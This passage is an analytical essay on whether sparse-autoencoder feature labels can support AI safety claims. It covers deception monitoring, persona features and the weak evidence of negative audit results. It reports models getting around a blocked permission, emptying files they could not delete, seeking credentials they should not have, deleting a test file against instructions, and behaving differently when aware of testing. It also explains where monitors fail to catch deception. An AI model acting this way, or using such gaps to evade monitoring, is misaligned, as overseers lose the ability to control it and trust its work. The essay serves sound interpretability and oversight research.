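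The monitoring flagged transcripts where a feature's highest activation was in the top 1% relative to a reference set. A Claude-based system then grouped these transcripts and discarded groups where the model was only reading about the concept or writing fiction. People reviewed the most worrying of the rest. These steps help distinguish text about deception from deception by the model, and are much better than trusting a feature's label.

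The published examples from Anthropic's monitoring do not test the feature labels. If 50 unrelated features each flag 1% of ordinary transcripts, together they will flag about 40% (1 − 0.99⁵⁰). The selection then depends almost entirely on the filtering, which keeps transcripts that look bad. The labels in the published examples therefore fit the model's behaviour partly because the process selected examples where they fit. Anthropic's account gives no figures for the monitoring's specificity or sensitivity.

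The card's wording goes further beyond the evidence in some episodes than in others. In one episode, the model lacked a tool for deleting files and emptied them instead, while a feature labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" was active. Anthropic describes this as a restriction that the model "internally represents as morally wrong", a strong conclusion to draw from one feature's label. In another episode, the model planned a way around a blocked permission while features for secrecy and policy violations were active. Here Anthropic concludes only that the features track the evasion, not that the model considered it wrong. It reached this more careful reading with a second method, an "activation verbalizer", a model trained to describe activations in words.

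Anthropic also found that amplifying a feature for a forbidden action often suppressed the action. When it amplified a feature labelled "unsafe and risky code", the model stopped searching for credentials it wasn't supposed to have, and often explicitly refused. Anthropic suggests that the feature makes the risk more prominent. An engineer who suppressed the feature to make the model safer might therefore remove a source of caution. The same could be true of "deception" features, so if suppressing them doesn't reduce lying, they may still play a role in it.

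Later cards make similar claims. Anthropic's June *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 uses interpretability analyses to support the claim that the model is aware when its actions are transgressive. For the November card on Claude Mythos 5.2, an investigator used interpretability tools to examine audit transcripts, and a judge scored them from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that internal signs that the model recognizes a test are connected to a concrete choice. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the forum writer cheema (2026) notes that 43% of transcripts reached this score, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5, and that the card says little about how this awareness changes behaviour. A judge can see that a sign and a choice occur together, but showing that one affects the other requires an intervention.

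In an experiment reported in the April card, Anthropic suppressed directions for test awareness made from matched prompts, and compared them with directions made from neutral pairs, such as a train arriving and a train leaving. Suppressing test awareness moderately increased misaligned behaviour, while the neutral directions had smaller or no clear effects. This intervention supports a causal claim much better than a feature's activation in a chosen transcript does.

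### Persona features

The best-supported safety claim about SAE features probably comes from a 2025 OpenAI study by Miles Wang and colleagues on emergent misalignment. Emergent misalignment occurs when training on a narrow kind of bad data, such as insecure code, makes a model give harmful answers to unrelated questions. The researchers compared GPT-4o's features before and after such training, looked for those that had become more active, and steered the model with them.

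"Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment" reports several "misaligned persona" features. The most important was a "toxic persona" feature, whose top examples include quotations from morally dubious characters. Adding it to the original model produced harmful answers, and subtracting it from the misaligned models made their answers less harmful. Its activation also helped predict which models were misaligned.

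Replacing a feature's label with a number shows how much a claim depends on the label. "Feature 10 became more active after bad training, and steering with it changes how often the model gives harmful answers" is still an important finding. Without labels, the consciousness study's finding is that steering with certain features changes the answer to one question after one kind of prompt, which no longer suggests anything about honesty.

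The word "persona" still needs separate evidence, because a feature could promote villainous language without representing a character. A crossed test like the one for deception would help. The general pattern also holds in smaller models. In Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, removing ten features from one layer substantially reduced misaligned answers while the text stayed coherent. Some misaligned answers remained, so those features weren't the only cause. Many features with alarming labels also became more active after training on good medical advice, though less than after bad advice. An increase in activation is therefore weak evidence without the steering results.

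Choosing features by behaviour doesn't solve the problem if something else varies with the behaviour. DeLeeuw and colleagues also ran 149 prompts about insider trading and found that unlabelled features separated replies that made the illegal trade from refusals. However, they built the prompts from different combinations of phrases, so the features may have detected the phrases that led to each reply. The labels of the most distinctive features, such as "Quantity fields in structured data", are consistent with that. *43 SAE features differentiate concealment from confession* similarly found that some of its concealment features reflected language patterns already present in the base model. Choosing the features with the largest differences often selects ones that respond to surface cues, as Ma and colleagues found for "reasoning" features.

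### Several labels at once

Many safety claims use more than one label. Suppose someone explains a harmful reply by a chain of five features, where the first is labelled as detecting a test, the second as representing a goal, and so on. If any label is wrong, the explanation is wrong.

Suppose that 34 of every 50 labels are sound. If the errors are independent, the chance that all five labels are sound is

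(34/50)⁵ = 0.68⁵ ≈ 0.15

so the explanation would have a wrong link about 85% of the time. The audit by Parkhamchuk and Payne gives a range around this assumption. By their full criteria 31 of 50 labels were sound, which makes the chance 9%. If a label only has to describe when the feature activates, 41 were sound and the chance is 37%.

But the errors are unlikely to be independent, since the same model usually writes all the labels from the same kind of examples. Suppose half of all topics are easy, with 90% of labels sound, and half are hard, with 46% sound, so the average is still 68%. If all five features concern the same topic, the chance that every label is sound rises to about 31%. The chance that all five are wrong also rises, from 0.3% to 2.3%, so agreement among five labels is less reassuring than it seems. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* makes a similar point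 about automated evaluators from one model family, whose agreement may reflect shared assumptions.

Labelling errors matter more when someone searches for a rare concept. Suppose that 20 features in an SAE with 65,000 respond when the model deceives someone, and 14 of them have a label that mentions deception. Suppose the labeller also wrongly gives such a label to one in every 1,000 of the other features. A search then returns 14 correct features and 65 incorrect ones, so only 18% of the results are right, even though the labeller is wrong about very few features overall. This makes it less surprising that more than 100 features labelled as "deception" failed to control a lie.

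Some claims can hold even if not all their labels are correct. An alarm that monitors five features can work if only one is labelled correctly, although the others may cause false alarms. But when Berg and colleagues steered with two to four features at once, a single mislabelled feature could have contributed much of the effect.

### Why "no deception found" is weaker

When a feature labelled "deception" is active, an auditor can read the transcript and see whether the model deceived anyone. A wrong label wastes some time, but the auditor can catch it. When no such feature is active, the auditor has no activation to investigate. The model may have been honest, but it is also possible that the SAE lacks a deception feature, or that the feature has the wrong label or failed to activate.

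Suppose there is an 80% chance that the SAE has a suitable feature, a 68% chance that its label is sound enough for the auditor to find it, and a 70% chance that it activates on a given deception. The chance of catching the deception is then 0.80 × 0.68 × 0.70, or about 38%. Suppose also that 10% of transcripts contain deception and that the alarm goes off for 5% of the honest ones.

| Result | Chance that the transcript contains deception |
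|---|---|
| Before checking | 10% |
| Alarm | 46% |
| No alarm | 7% |

An alarm makes deception more than four times as likely, but the absence of one barely lowers the estimated probability. Checking many more transcripts doesn't necessarily help, because the same missing or mislabelled feature affects the check on every transcript.

In an example from Anthropic's April card, the model deleted a test file that its changes had broken, despite instructions not to modify test files. The activation verbalizer's output mentioned grading on about 10% of the tokens, with phrases such as "grading will check this", but no SAE feature for awareness of a grader was active. Anthropic trusted the verbalizer and suggested that its SAE might be too small to have learned the feature. An auditor with only the SAE would have found no sign of grader awareness. Training data also matters, since SAEs for Llama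 3.1 8B trained only on general text revealed far fewer features related to misalignment than SAEs trained on conversations.

An audit's result can also depend on its language, because features that respond to content in English may miss the same content in Serbian Cyrillic. A negative result from English transcripts is therefore weak evidence about other languages.

For Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reported that its monitoring found no long-horizon strategic deception. Anthropic didn't present this as a result about features, but the strength of any such finding depends on how likely the monitor is to catch a real case. Developers could estimate that likelihood by planting known lies among ordinary transcripts and reporting how many the monitor catches. The estimate would probably be too high for strategic deception, because the lies researchers know how to plant tend to be simple or role-played,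 and Smith and colleagues doubt that such lies are good examples of it.
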